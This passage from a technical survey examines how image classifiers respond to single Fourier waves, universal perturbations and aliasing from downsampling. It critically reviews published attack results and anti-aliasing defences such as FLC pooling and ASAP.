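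An improved heat map does not guarantee better accuracy, even on common corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as fog but looked quite different. The network's heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

A single map also cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. Natural images contain little energy at high frequencies, so a wave of fixed size is much stronger there relative to what the network saw in training. The network may fail because the pattern is unfamiliar, even if it learned nothing from those frequencies. In a plain linear classifier, for example, gradient descent never changes the weight on a frequency that is absent from the training images, so any sensitivity there comes from the random initial weights.

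Krishnamachari and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 architecture on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the difference between their maps for the two datasets must come from the images or the training settings. Huang and colleagues likewise found that naturally trained ResNet-18 networks were sensitive to both low and high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but mainly to low ones on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Tsuzuku and Sato compared different architectures on the same images. In most cases, fully connected networks lacked the highly sensitive spots found in convolutional networks, which suggests that the architecture matters too.

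## Single waves that fool a network on most images

In 2018, an argument about convolution led Tsuzuku and Sato to look for single waves that work as universal perturbations. Unlike Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem, the argument does not depend on training.

### Why waves disturb convolutional layers most

A linear layer M turns a perturbation δ into Mδ. Among all δ of ℓ2 length 1, the one that gives the longest Mδ is called the top right singular vector of M, and the length of Mδ is the largest singular value. For a convolution with stride 1 and wrap-around padding, the convolution theorem shows what this vector looks like. The layer multiplies the Fourier coefficient of δ at frequency k by a number mₖ, so

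‖Mδ‖² = Σₖ |mₖ|² · |F(δ)ₖ|².

The squared coefficients of δ add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the |mₖ|² and cannot exceed the largest of them. A wave at the frequency with the largest multiplier reaches this limit.

For example, the smoothing filter from the first section has multipliers 1, ½, 0 and ½. A perturbation of length 1 at frequency 0 changes the output by 1. Splitting its energy equally between frequencies 0 and 2 reduces the change to 0.71.

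A layer with several channels has a small matrix at each frequency instead of a single number, with one column per input channel and one row per output channel. Stacking layers multiplies the matrices at each frequency, and a skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, adds the identity matrix. A normalisation layer in a trained network multiplies each channel by a fixed number, which only rescales the rows. None of these operations mixes frequencies, so the most sensitive input direction in a stack of such layers is still a single frequency, with some mix of the colour channels.

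Tsuzuku and Sato state only that the singular vectors "can be chosen" as waves. This follows from the structure of the network, so it holds for any weights, including random ones. It does not determine which frequency has the largest singular value or how much larger that value is than the others. For example, a filter that copies the image has a multiplier of 1 at every frequency, so changing a single pixel moves the output as far as adding a wave of the same norm.

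### From hidden layers to labels

The argument is about the output of the convolutional layers, but the label also depends on the final classification layer. Suppose the convolutions copy a 32 × 32 greyscale image and the last layer reads only the top-left pixel. A change of length 1 to that pixel moves the score by 1, but a wave of the same length moves it by at most 0.044.

ResNets and many other practical networks average each channel over all positions before the last layer. In a linear stride-1 network, this average depends only on frequency 0, so waves at other frequencies can't change any score. With ReLUs, they can. As shown earlier, a ReLU turns the wave (−1, 1, −1, 1), whose average is 0, into (0, 1, 0, 1), whose average is ½. Strides can have a similar effect through aliasing. If single waves fool such a network, the linear argument can explain only part of why.

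In a ReLU network, the matrix that maps small input changes to changes in a hidden layer depends on which units the image activates, so its singular vectors need not be waves. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, computed similar vectors for real networks. They searched for the single perturbation, with a pixel ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, that most changed a chosen hidden layer's output across 64 images. The resulting perturbations looked like patterns of edges. Of 50,000 ImageNet images, the best perturbations changed the predicted label of 52% for VGG-16, 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet50. Perturbations computed from early layers tended to change more labels than those from late layers.

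Disturbing a hidden layer more did not reliably fool the network more often. In VGG-16, one layer had a singular value more than five times that of another, but the fool ratios were 50% and 52%. Layers differ in scale, though, so their singular values are not strictly comparable. A follow-up, *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), adds a limit on how many input values the perturbation can change, which rules out waves that cover the whole image.

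### The single Fourier attack

Tsuzuku and Sato tested the idea with an attack that needs only the network's predicted labels:

1. Choose a frequency (i, j).
2. Combine the Fourier basis function at (i, j) with its mirror partner to get a real wave.
3. Scale the wave so that no pixel changes by more than ε. Add it to all three colour channels and clip the result to the valid range.
4. Compare the network's labels before and after on a batch of images. Repeat for every frequency and keep the one with the highest fool ratio.

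The search has two unknowns, both integers, so a 32 × 32 grid gives 1,024 patterns to try. A frequency's mirror partner gives the same wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle, so all 1,024 patterns are orthogonal.

Small filters respond similarly to neighbouring frequencies, so a search may be able to save time by skipping most of the grid. When Tsuzuku and Sato trained 3 × 3 convolutional layers to respond as strongly as possible to one wave, the layers also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency.

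The attack adds the same wave to red, green and blue, but the linear argument allows any mix of colours. The attack may therefore miss stronger waves, as Soklaski and colleagues' tests with independent signs suggest. Yin and colleagues described the same kind of attack at about the same time.

### Fool ratios

For the smaller datasets, Tsuzuku and Sato chose the best frequency separately for each network. The table gives the fool ratio of the wave and, in brackets, the ratio for random noise with the same ℓ∞ limit.

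| Dataset and limit | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 63% (5%) | 82% (8%) | 72% (7%) | 51% (5%) |
| CIFAR-100, 10/255 | 83% (13%) | 94% (26%) | 96% (26%) | 72% (23%) |
| SVHN, 30/255 | 65% (3%) | 91% (5%) | 0% (0%) | 51% (5%) |
| FashionMNIST, 30/255 | 13% (5%) | 48% (11%) | 84% (8%) | 57% (13%) |
| MNIST, 30/255 | 0.4% (0.1%) | 90% (56%) | 0.1% (0%) | 0.2% (0.1%) |

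Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019), in *Absum*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and the same limit. The worst wave reduced accuracy from 95% to 11%, while accuracy averaged over all waves was 69%. The damage therefore depends heavily on the wave's frequency, as the linear theory predicts. But Tsuzuku and Sato count hundreds of orthogonal waves to which the CIFAR networks are sensitive.

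The attack failed on three of the four MNIST networks. It fooled the fourth, a WideResNet, on 90% of images, but random noise also changed that network's label on 56%, so the result is weak evidence of a special weakness to waves. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that the attack mostly failed because networks learn the true signal better on such an easy, uniform dataset. Clipping probably contributes too, because MNIST images are mostly pure black and clipping removes the half of each cycle that would darken a black pixel. But in Kanai and colleagues' tests, MNIST networks trained with standard weight penalties kept 78% to 87% accuracy even under the worst wave at a much larger amplitude, 80/255.

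The VGG network on SVHN never changed its label under either the wave or random noise, although the other three SVHN networks were easy to fool. This may be a training failure, because a network that gives every image the same label has a fool ratio of zero under any perturbation. About 20% of SVHN images show the digit 1, and Kanai and colleagues found that some of their training settings produced networks that labeled every image "1".

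Tsuzuku and Sato point to max-pooling, which mixes frequencies, to explain why LeNet and DenseNet were harder to fool than the other networks. But VGG also uses max-pooling, and the attack changed its predicted label on 96% of CIFAR-100 images.

For ImageNet, they averaged the heat maps of four networks and attacked all four with the frequency that scored best on average, so the same pattern was used on every image and every network.

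| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8% | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| Random noise, 20/255 | 15% | 16% | 20% | 17% |
| Single wave, 10/255 | 35% | 39% | 50% | 37% |
| Single wave, 20/255 | 62% | 69% | 76% | 64% |
| Optimised universal perturbation, 10/255 | 46% | 50% | 65% | 56% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the optimised perturbations in the last row for their own networks. Tsuzuku and Sato trained the networks in the table themselves and report the most successful of these perturbations for each one. The ratios in the last row are therefore lower than the 78% to 94% in the original work, which tested each perturbation on the network it was computed for. A wave that requires no model comes within 11 to 19 percentage points of these transferred perturbations.

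Replacing each value of the wave with +ε or −ε, according to its sign, raised the fool ratio by 1 to 10 points at ε = 10/255 but gave mixed results at ε = 20/255. The replacement also raises the wave's ℓ2 norm by about 41%, which could explain the gain at 10/255.

The linear argument does not explain why one frequency works on four different architectures, because it implies that the most effective frequency depends on each network's weights. The networks were trained on the same images and all use small filters and repeated downsampling, and any of these could be the reason.

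### Are the comparisons fair?

Random noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each pixel has an ℓ2 norm about 18% smaller than that of a wave with amplitude ε, which makes it a slightly weaker baseline. This difference does not explain why the noise changes fewer labels. On ImageNet, random noise at 20/255 has about 1.6 times the ℓ2 norm of the wave at 10/255, yet it changes less than half as many labels.

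Tsuzuku and Sato also changed single pixels to check whether networks are equally sensitive in pixel coordinates. Raising one pixel to its maximum gave fool ratios of almost 0% on every dataset. The table compares the ℓ2 norms over all three colour channels, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Wave | Single pixel, at most |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| SVHN, 30/255 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
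| ImageNet, 20/255 | 21.5 | 1.7 |

A single-pixel change reaches a size of 1.7 only if the pixel was black before. On CIFAR-10, the wave and the pixel change are similar in size, so the comparison is reasonably fair and supports the view that waves play a special role. On ImageNet, the wave is more than 12 times as large as the pixel change, so the failure of single pixels there isn't evidence about whether the direction of a change matters.

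The fully connected network, which has two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each, is the control for architecture. Its heat maps mostly lacked sensitive spots. It was given the same images as the convolutional networks, so the images alone cannot explain the difference. However, the fully connected network may be harder to fool in every direction. Ruling this out would require ℓ2 measurements, as with the RobustBench tests.

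A toy experiment suggests how convolution could make repeating patterns effective. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, trained small networks on just two images, one with a vertical black stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. To fool the fully connected network, the attack mainly added a single stripe in the centre. To fool the convolutional network, it added stripes all over the image, with an ℓ2 norm of 12.6, compared with 25.1 for the fully connected network. A convolutional network detects a stripe wherever it appears, so many faint stripes can add up to strong evidence for the wrong class. Benz and colleagues call the link to vulnerability vague, and two training images are very little evidence for it.

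One fixed pattern can also fool a network that has no convolutions in the usual sense. Benz and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer, which applies the same weights to every patch of an image, is extremely vulnerable to universal perturbations. Sharing weights across positions may therefore matter more than convolution itself.

### Reducing the largest singular values

If large singular values cause the sensitivity to waves, reducing them should weaken the attack. Kanai and colleagues tested this in 2019 by limiting the largest singular value of each convolutional layer during training. They also tried Absum, which takes less computation and penalizes the absolute value of the sum of each filter's weights. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with weight decay as the standard penalty.

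| Training | Unperturbed images | Average wave | Worst wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 94.7% | 69.1% | 11.4% |
| Absum | 89.7% | 79.1% | 53.9% |
| Limit on singular values | 88.4% | 85.6% | 74.0% |

The large gain under the worst wave supports the explanation, but it is not specific to waves, because limiting a layer's largest singular value restricts how much the layer can amplify any perturbation.

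The success of Absum is harder to explain in linear terms. The sum of a filter's weights is its multiplier at frequency 0, and keeping that sum small does not limit the filter's response to other waves. Kanai and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that a ReLU's outputs are never negative, so the next layer's input has a large constant part. Since a ReLU also turns part of a wave into a constant, Absum may reduce later layers' response to that constant.

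Kanai and colleagues suggest that a shared sensitivity to waves also helps adversarial perturbations transfer between networks. On CIFAR-10, limiting the singular values raised accuracy under transferred PGD perturbations of size 4/255 from 16% to 49%. But on SVHN, accuracy fell from 54% to 46% with this method and to 49% with Absum. Absum also didn't protect against white-box PGD unless they combined it with adversarial training. Sensitivity to waves is therefore only part of what makes these networks vulnerable.

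### The spectra of universal perturbations

If networks share a weakness to certain waves, universal perturbations found by other methods should contain those waves. Tsuzuku and Sato plotted the spectra of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' perturbations for six ImageNet networks. The spectra were strongest at low and middle frequencies, where Tsuzuku and Sato's heat maps also showed the greatest sensitivity. They compared the plots by eye, and the perturbations and heat maps came from different networks.

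Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, concluded instead that universal perturbations able to fool a network on most images are "a strictly high-frequency (HF) phenomenon". Smoothing the perturbation or removing its high frequencies made it fool the network on fewer images. Removing the low frequencies had much less effect. The fool ratio at 10/255 fell only from 94.4% to 90.1% on VGG-19 and from 86.7% to 78.4% on ResNet152.

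The disagreement is partly about terminology. The filter removed frequencies below 30 cycles per image in both directions, where the maximum is 112. These are about 7% of all frequencies, so the frequencies Zhang and colleagues call high include most of those Tsuzuku and Sato call middle.

The word "strictly" in Zhang and colleagues' claim is still too strong. They see no conflict with Yin and colleagues' work because they take it to be mainly about perturbations made for individual images. But the single waves in Yin and colleagues' ImageNet maps, all of 31 cycles or fewer, are also universal perturbations, and some of them made the network misclassify most images. Low-frequency universal perturbations therefore exist, although they may need a larger budget.

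Zhang and colleagues found better evidence that finer detail matters by testing VGG-19 on hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. With the cutoff at 12 cycles, the network classified 16% of images correctly from the low frequencies alone and 23% from the high frequencies alone. It gave 16% of the hybrids the label of the high-frequency photograph and only 0.9% the label of the low-frequency one. A universal perturbation may override the image in the same way. In VGG-19's later layers, the activations for a perturbed image resembled those for the perturbation alone more than those for the original image.

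Their statistical evidence is less clear. They ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by how often the attack succeeded and again by how widely the images' spectra were spread. They reported a cosine similarity of 0.68 between the two rankings. If they used the raw ranks, this is little evidence of a relationship, because two unrelated rankings of 1,000 items have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

Patterns from computer graphics can also serve as universal perturbations. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested Gabor noise, a sum of short waves scattered over the image, and Perlin noise, which resembles marble or wood grain. They drew 1,000 random patterns of each kind, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. On the ImageNet network Inception v3, which misclassifies 22% of unperturbed images,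 the median Gabor pattern raised the error to 49% and the median Perlin pattern raised it to 58%. The most effective Perlin pattern raised it to 73%, while random noise raised it only to 27%.

The effect of frequency depended on the kind of noise. Gabor patterns with longer waves fooled all five networks more often, with correlations of at least 0.52 between wavelength and error. For Perlin noise, narrower bands worked better on the four networks without adversarial training. Co and colleagues measure frequency by how often edges follow one another, which differs from Fourier frequency. Even so, their results do not suggest that finer patterns are always more effective. They also note that the patterns look like Khrulkov and Oseledets' perturbations for early layers, and suggest that both exploit simple features such as edges.

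A perturbation's spectrum also depends on the method that produced it, as Yin and colleagues warned in 2019. The effect can be large among recent attacks that make a new perturbation for each image. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) adjusts an image through a generative model's compressed representation instead of its pixels, and its perturbations are concentrated near frequency 0. Perturbations from two pixel-based attacks in the same comparison had much more energy at higher frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested PGD with a limit of 8/255 on a vision-language model. The attack succeeded 79% of the time when confined to low frequencies and 82% when confined to high ones.

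## Downsampling and aliasing as a source of vulnerability

Tsuzuku and Sato's argument about single waves starts from layers with stride 1. Practical networks also downsample the image, which can cause aliasing, the folding of high frequencies onto low ones. Several researchers suspect that attacks exploit aliasing, because it can turn a pattern too fine for people to notice into a coarse one inside the network.

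### How fine stripes turn into brightness

A layer with stride 2 that otherwise copies its input reduces the row of pixels (+1, −1, +1, −1) to (+1, +1), a uniform increase in brightness, because it keeps only the first and third pixels. If the pattern shifts by one pixel, the output is (−1, −1), a uniform decrease.

In general, a layer with stride s makes frequencies indistinguishable if they are equal modulo N/s, where N is the number of pixels in a row. The wave at frequency k has the value exp(2πikn/N) at pixel n, and the layer keeps only the pixels n = 0, s, 2s and so on. Raising k by N/s multiplies the value at pixel sm by exp(2πim), which is 1 for every integer m, so the kept pixels don't change. With 32 pixels and stride 2, for example, frequencies 3 and 19 become indistinguishable. Index 19 stands for a wave of 13 cycles, so after sampling, 13 cycles look like 3.

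Downsampling by a factor of s adds together the coefficients of waves that alias to the same frequency. For images, Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, describe this as cutting the spectrum into s × s equal blocks and laying them on top of each other. With a unitary DFT, each new coefficient is the sum of s² old ones, divided by s. For an image N pixels on a side, the standard way to prevent aliasing is to filter out all waves with N/(2s) or more cycles along either axis before sampling.

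### The most sensitive directions of a strided layer

For a layer with stride s, where s divides N, Tsuzuku and Sato proved that each singular vector can be chosen as a combination of waves whose indices are equal modulo N/s in both directions, which are exactly the waves that downsampling maps to the same frequency. This holds because the convolution doesn't mix frequencies and the sampling only adds up the waves within each group. The result also applies to average pooling, which is a strided convolution with equal weights.

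In the copying layer with stride 2, for example, the stripes (½, −½, ½, −½) have length 1 and change the output by (½, ½), which has length 0.71. Adding a constant of equal strength and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0), which changes the output by a vector of length 1. The best perturbation is now a mix of two waves that changes only the pixels that the layer keeps.

Each further stride enlarges the groups of frequencies that alias together. A typical ImageNet network reduces 224 pixels per side to 7, a total stride of 32. If all its layers were linear, 1,024 frequencies would fold onto each of the 49 that remain. The most sensitive direction could then be a mix of up to 1,024 waves, so the linear theory no longer predicts that a single wave does the most damage. Aliasing also gives high-frequency waves a way to affect the label. In a linear network that averages over positions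 before its last layer, a total stride of 32 lets every wave whose two indices are both multiples of 7 affect the scores. Without downsampling, only frequency 0 could affect them.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, built an aliasing attack by hand against a small system that computes horizontal brightness differences with a stride. The attacker sets the pixels that survive downsampling to get the desired output and uses the discarded ones to make the change less visible. With each pixel changed by at most 16/255, the perturbation was hard to see but drastically changed the output.

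### Do trained networks prevent aliasing?

A convolutional layer could learn to filter out high frequencies before its stride downsamples the signal. Ribeiro and Schön checked whether this happens in a ResNet34 trained on ImageNet. They counted a coefficient as aliased if a folded frequency contributed more than a tenth of the magnitude of the largest coefficient. About half of the coefficients were aliased, averaged over the network's seven downsampling points.

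Aliasing does not necessarily destroy information. In another experiment, Ribeiro and Schön trained networks to tell apart 400 wave patterns, many of which become identical when sampled at every second pixel. A ResNet20 reached 99.2% accuracy although more than half of its coefficients were aliased, and ResNets did better than fully connected networks, which never downsample. More channels helped, but more layers did not. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that the channels carry complementary information. If one carries the sum of two aliased waves and another their difference, later layers can recover both.

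How much aliasing reduces accuracy seems to depend on whether a network's filters are learned. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) reports that blurring the input to three strided skip connections left a ResNet18's accuracy on flower photographs unchanged but raised the accuracy of a network with fixed filters from 72% to 81%.

When Ribeiro and Schön attacked the ResNet34 with 100 steps of PGD, the share of aliased coefficients rose only slightly, and they concluded that aliasing is probably not the main weakness. But this share is a coarse measure, because a perturbation can change the value of an already aliased coefficient without affecting it.

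In *Aliasing and adversarial robust generalization of CNNs*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2022) measured aliasing by downsampling each feature map (the output of one channel in a layer) with and without aliasing and taking the ℓ1 distance between the two spectra. Among WideResNet-28-10 networks for CIFAR-10, those with less aliasing had higher accuracy under AutoAttack. The correlation between aliasing and accuracy ranged from −0.77 to −0.97 across the four downsampling points.

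Much of this correlation may reflect the difference between the naturally trained networks, which had more aliasing and no robust accuracy, and the adversarially trained ones, which had less aliasing and substantial robust accuracy. The relationship is less consistent among adversarially trained networks. In a separate comparison of PreAct ResNet-18 networks trained this way, the one with the least aliasing (3.99) kept 47% accuracy under PGD, while one with 6.30 kept 56%. The aliasing measure also isn't normalized by the total strength of the feature map, so a network with smaller activations would score lower even if the same fraction of its signal were aliased.

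### Anti-aliasing without adversarial training

A better test is to remove aliasing and measure how robustness changes. The usual starting point is blur pooling, which applies a low-pass filter before downsampling. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) describes the method, which also works with max-pooling.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba went further and changed three kinds of layer:

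- Before a stride of S, the network blurs the feature map, aiming to remove what would fold.
- Around max-pooling, it blurs both before and after taking the maximum at every position, and only then samples.
- Around each ReLU, it doubles the resolution of the feature map, applies the ReLU, blurs and returns to the old resolution. A ReLU creates new high frequencies, and a polynomial of degree 4, which multiplies the highest frequency by at most 4, approximates it well.

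They also replaced the ReLU with a "quantile ReLU", which first raises all values in a channel, if necessary, so that 60% of them stay above zero. The ReLU then discards less of the signal.

The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD with a pixel ℓ∞ limit.

| Network | Unperturbed | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
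| Standard, blurred input | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Anti-aliased | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |
| Adversarially trained, first two blocks anti-aliased | 83.0% | 74.2% | 62.6% | 39.5% |

The gain is large at 2/255 but small at 8/255. Accuracy on unperturbed images also drops by 6 points, and by 18 points on Tiny ImageNet. Changing only the first two or three of the network's five blocks nearly always gave most of the benefit. The changes usually added 10% to 30% to the training time, while adversarial training typically added 200% to 300%.

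*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) introduces FrequencyLowCut (FLC) pooling, which changes only a network's downsampling step. FLC pooling transforms each feature map with the DFT, keeps the lower half of the frequencies in each direction and transforms back. A 32 × 32 map keeps 256 of its 1,024 coefficients and becomes 16 × 16. This removes the frequencies that would alias, whereas a blur only weakens them.

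With natural training on CIFAR-10, FLC pooling made little difference. A PreAct ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 7.2% to 10.0%, and its accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 95.1% to 94.7%. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that removing aliasing is not enough to make a network robust.

The sharp cut causes ringing, in which faint copies of edges appear next to the originals, because a rectangle in the frequency domain corresponds to a rippling filter in pixels. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) treats this as a form of spectral leakage. Its method, aliasing and spectral artifact-free pooling (ASAP), multiplies the spectrum by a Hamming window, a smooth curve that is 1 at frequency 0 and falls to about 0.09 at the highest frequency, before making the same cut. It also alternates the order in which the DFT handles rows and columns, because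 repeated transforms had slightly shifted the image.

On ImageNet, a naturally trained ResNet-50 had 0.07% accuracy under APGD, a version of PGD with an adaptive step size, with perturbations limited to 1/255. FLC pooling raised this to 0.53% and ASAP to 0.67%. The best result for any of the five architectures was 1.32%. Under a single gradient step of the same size, ASAP raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 36% to 58%, so the defence looks much stronger under a weak attack. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) used ASAP to make networks' explanations cleaner, which doesn't depend on robustness to attacks.

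Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba may have found much larger gains because aliasing from ReLUs matters, and FLC and ASAP do not change the ReLUs. Another possibility is that the quantile ReLU helps because it makes the network more nearly linear, by passing most values through with only a constant added. On ResNet-50, blurring alone gave clearly lower robustness than blurring with the quantile ReLU.

The attacks may also have been too weak. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba used only gradient attacks. They argue that gradient masking is not a concern because their layers are differentiable, but the gradient of a differentiable layer can still point in an unhelpful direction. On Tiny ImageNet, their ResNet-50 with both defences kept 56.3% accuracy under a one-step ℓ2 attack and 54.4% when the budget was four times as large. Such a small drop could mean that the attack stepped in a poor direction. AutoAttack,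 which includes a gradient-free attack, would be a better test.

### The collapse of single-step adversarial training

FLC pooling made a much bigger difference in adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Using one step instead of many takes far less computation, but training can suddenly fail, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. The network still resists one-step perturbations, but its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within a few passes through the data.

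Grabinski and colleagues (2022) found that aliasing jumped at the moment of the collapse and stayed high. AutoAttack's perturbations also moved to higher frequencies after the collapse. Stopping training when aliasing rose more than 33% above its recent median worked about as well as testing the network with PGD after every epoch. The timing does not show whether aliasing caused the collapse or resulted from it, because a network that starts to rely on high frequencies will also produce more aliasing.

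Grabinski and colleagues' FLC experiments come closer to a causal test, because they change the downsampling but keep the one-step training. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at a limit of 8/255. The first three columns of figures are for PreAct ResNet-18, and the last is for WideResNet-28-10. Wavelet pooling keeps the low-frequency part of a wavelet transform.

| Downsampling | Unperturbed | FGSM | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, WideResNet |
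|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.8% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Standard, stopped early | 82.9% | 61.7% | 3.8% | 28.5% |
| Blur pooling | 86.2% | 78.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.0% | 64.2% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| FLC pooling | 84.8% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 38.4% |

The gain holds under AutoAttack at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, provided that the network is also adversarially trained. Blur pooling, which reduces aliasing without removing it, did not prevent the collapse. Training with FLC pooling and FGSM took 34.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 27.3 for FGSM alone and 115.4 for PGD. On ImageNet, FLC pooling with FGSM training reached 27.3% robust accuracy at 4/255, about one point more than an earlier FGSM-trained network. The best network in the comparison reached 35.0%, but took more computation to train.

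The results on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, are doubtful. The network with FLC pooling had 36.3% accuracy under PGD but 49.6% under AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack is tuned to the CIFAR datasets.

When standard training does not collapse, FLC pooling improves robustness only modestly. On CIFAR-100, where none of the networks collapsed, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.1% to 15.4%. Grabinski and colleagues' ASAP experiments suggest an even smaller effect on CIFAR-10, where a standard PreAct ResNet-18 trained with FGSM kept 32.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 33.2% with either FLC pooling or ASAP.

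In the same experiments, a standard ResNet-18 averaged 21.1% over three runs with a standard deviation of 14.9 points, which is consistent with two runs near 32% and one near zero. FLC pooling averaged 32.2%, so the standard runs that did not collapse were probably about as robust as those with FLC pooling. For WideResNet-50-2, FLC pooling had a standard deviation of 11.8 points, so at least one run seems to have gone wrong, while ASAP was stable at 37.6%. Alias-free pooling appears mainly to make one-step training more reliable, and to do much less for networks that would train successfully without it.

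### Aliasing or high frequencies?

Low-pass filtering before downsampling removes the frequencies that would otherwise alias. Unlike in a standard network, fine detail in an alias-free network therefore doesn't appear as coarse structure, and it doesn't reach the later layers at all. Either change could explain the gains in robustness.

Blurring the input to remove high frequencies, without changing the network, shows how much the second change can do alone. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's test, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by 18 points, compared with 50 points for the full set of changes. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy only from 4.0% to 4.2%, while the full set reached 21.8%. The control is imperfect because the blur, with weights proportional to 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, leaves a quarter of the amplitude at the frequency where aliasing begins for stride 2, and the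 ReLUs create new high frequencies that can still alias.

Other evidence also suggests that ignoring high frequencies is not enough to make a network robust. Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained on images without high frequencies, had almost no accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Shao and colleagues pushed networks towards low frequencies by scrambling the phases of the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images, but this improved robustness only slightly. Filtering the images instead, which is more common, did not improve robustness.

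*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain* (Liao, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to the opposing view. Replacing the first layers of convolutional networks with a block-wise DCT made the networks more robust to white-box and black-box attacks, and the lower-frequency components contributed most to the improvement.

The opposite control is to prevent aliasing while keeping the high frequencies. *Beware of Aliases* (2024) tried this in networks that sharpen blurred photographs. It measured how close the restored images were to the true ones using PSNR, where higher is better. After ten steps of PGD, the standard Restormer network scored 9.0 decibels, compared with 16.0 with FLC pooling and 18.9 with a pooling method that preserves the signal's frequencies. Keeping the high frequencies improved the result, which suggests that FLC pooling does not work by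 discarding them. But restoring a sharp image requires fine detail, so the frequency-preserving method may have an advantage here that it would not have in classification.

*Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports gains in both accuracy and adversarial robustness for networks that label every pixel of an image. It measures the risk of aliasing as the share of a feature map's power that lies above the highest frequency that downsampling can preserve. This measure is ambiguous because it falls when high frequencies weaken for any reason.

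The FLC experiments lack two controls that would help explain why one-step training collapses. The first is a standard network trained with FGSM on images without high frequencies. The second is a network, also trained with FGSM, whose downsampling moves the high frequencies into separate channels instead of deleting them. If only the second network avoided the collapse, aliasing would be the more likely cause.

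### Shifts, noise and the price of invariance

Much of the recent work on alias-free networks concerns attackers who shift the image instead of adding a perturbation. A one-pixel shift can reverse a strided layer's output, as the stripes at the start of this section illustrate. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) describes a convolutional network whose output provably stays the same under wrap-around shifts, even by a fraction of a pixel. It also shows that these fractional shifts fool networks that withstand whole-pixel shifts.

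*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) extended the idea to a vision transformer, whose first step is in effect a strided convolution. The model downsamples by cutting high frequencies in the Fourier domain, as FLC pooling does. On ImageNet, the worst whole-pixel shift within a fixed grid reduced a small standard model's accuracy from 70.4% to 50.9%, but reduced the alias-free version's only from 70.5% to 69.9%. A model that resists shifts may still be vulnerable to norm-bounded perturbations, which can be any pattern of the permitted size.

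*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that the effect of Gaussian noise falls with the square of the downsampling factor if the network filters properly first. Downsampling by a factor of s then keeps only one in s² of the frequencies over which the noise is spread. This may help explain why a ResNet-50 with Grabinski and colleagues' ASAP reached 51% accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, compared with 41% for a standard ResNet-50, although the two networks came from different training runs. An attacker, however, can avoid the filter by putting the whole perturbation budget into the frequencies that pass through it.

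Complete invariance to shifts can even make a network easier to fool. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) proved that the margin of a shift-invariant linear classifier depends only on the images' average brightness. Suppose one 32 × 32 image has a white dot on a grey background and another has a black dot in the same place, each dot one pixel in size and differing from grey by 1. An ordinary linear classifier can use that pixel alone, so an attacker needs an ℓ2 change of 1 to fool it. A shift-invariant one must weight all pixels equally, so an ℓ2 change of 1/32, spread over the whole image, is enough. Singla and colleagues also found that shift-invariant networks with realistic architectures were less robust on real datasets.

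## Which directions a network prefers to learn

Downsampling also affects which patterns a network learns. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured this effect with artificial images in which a single pattern identifies the class.

### One informative direction

Each image in these datasets is a vector

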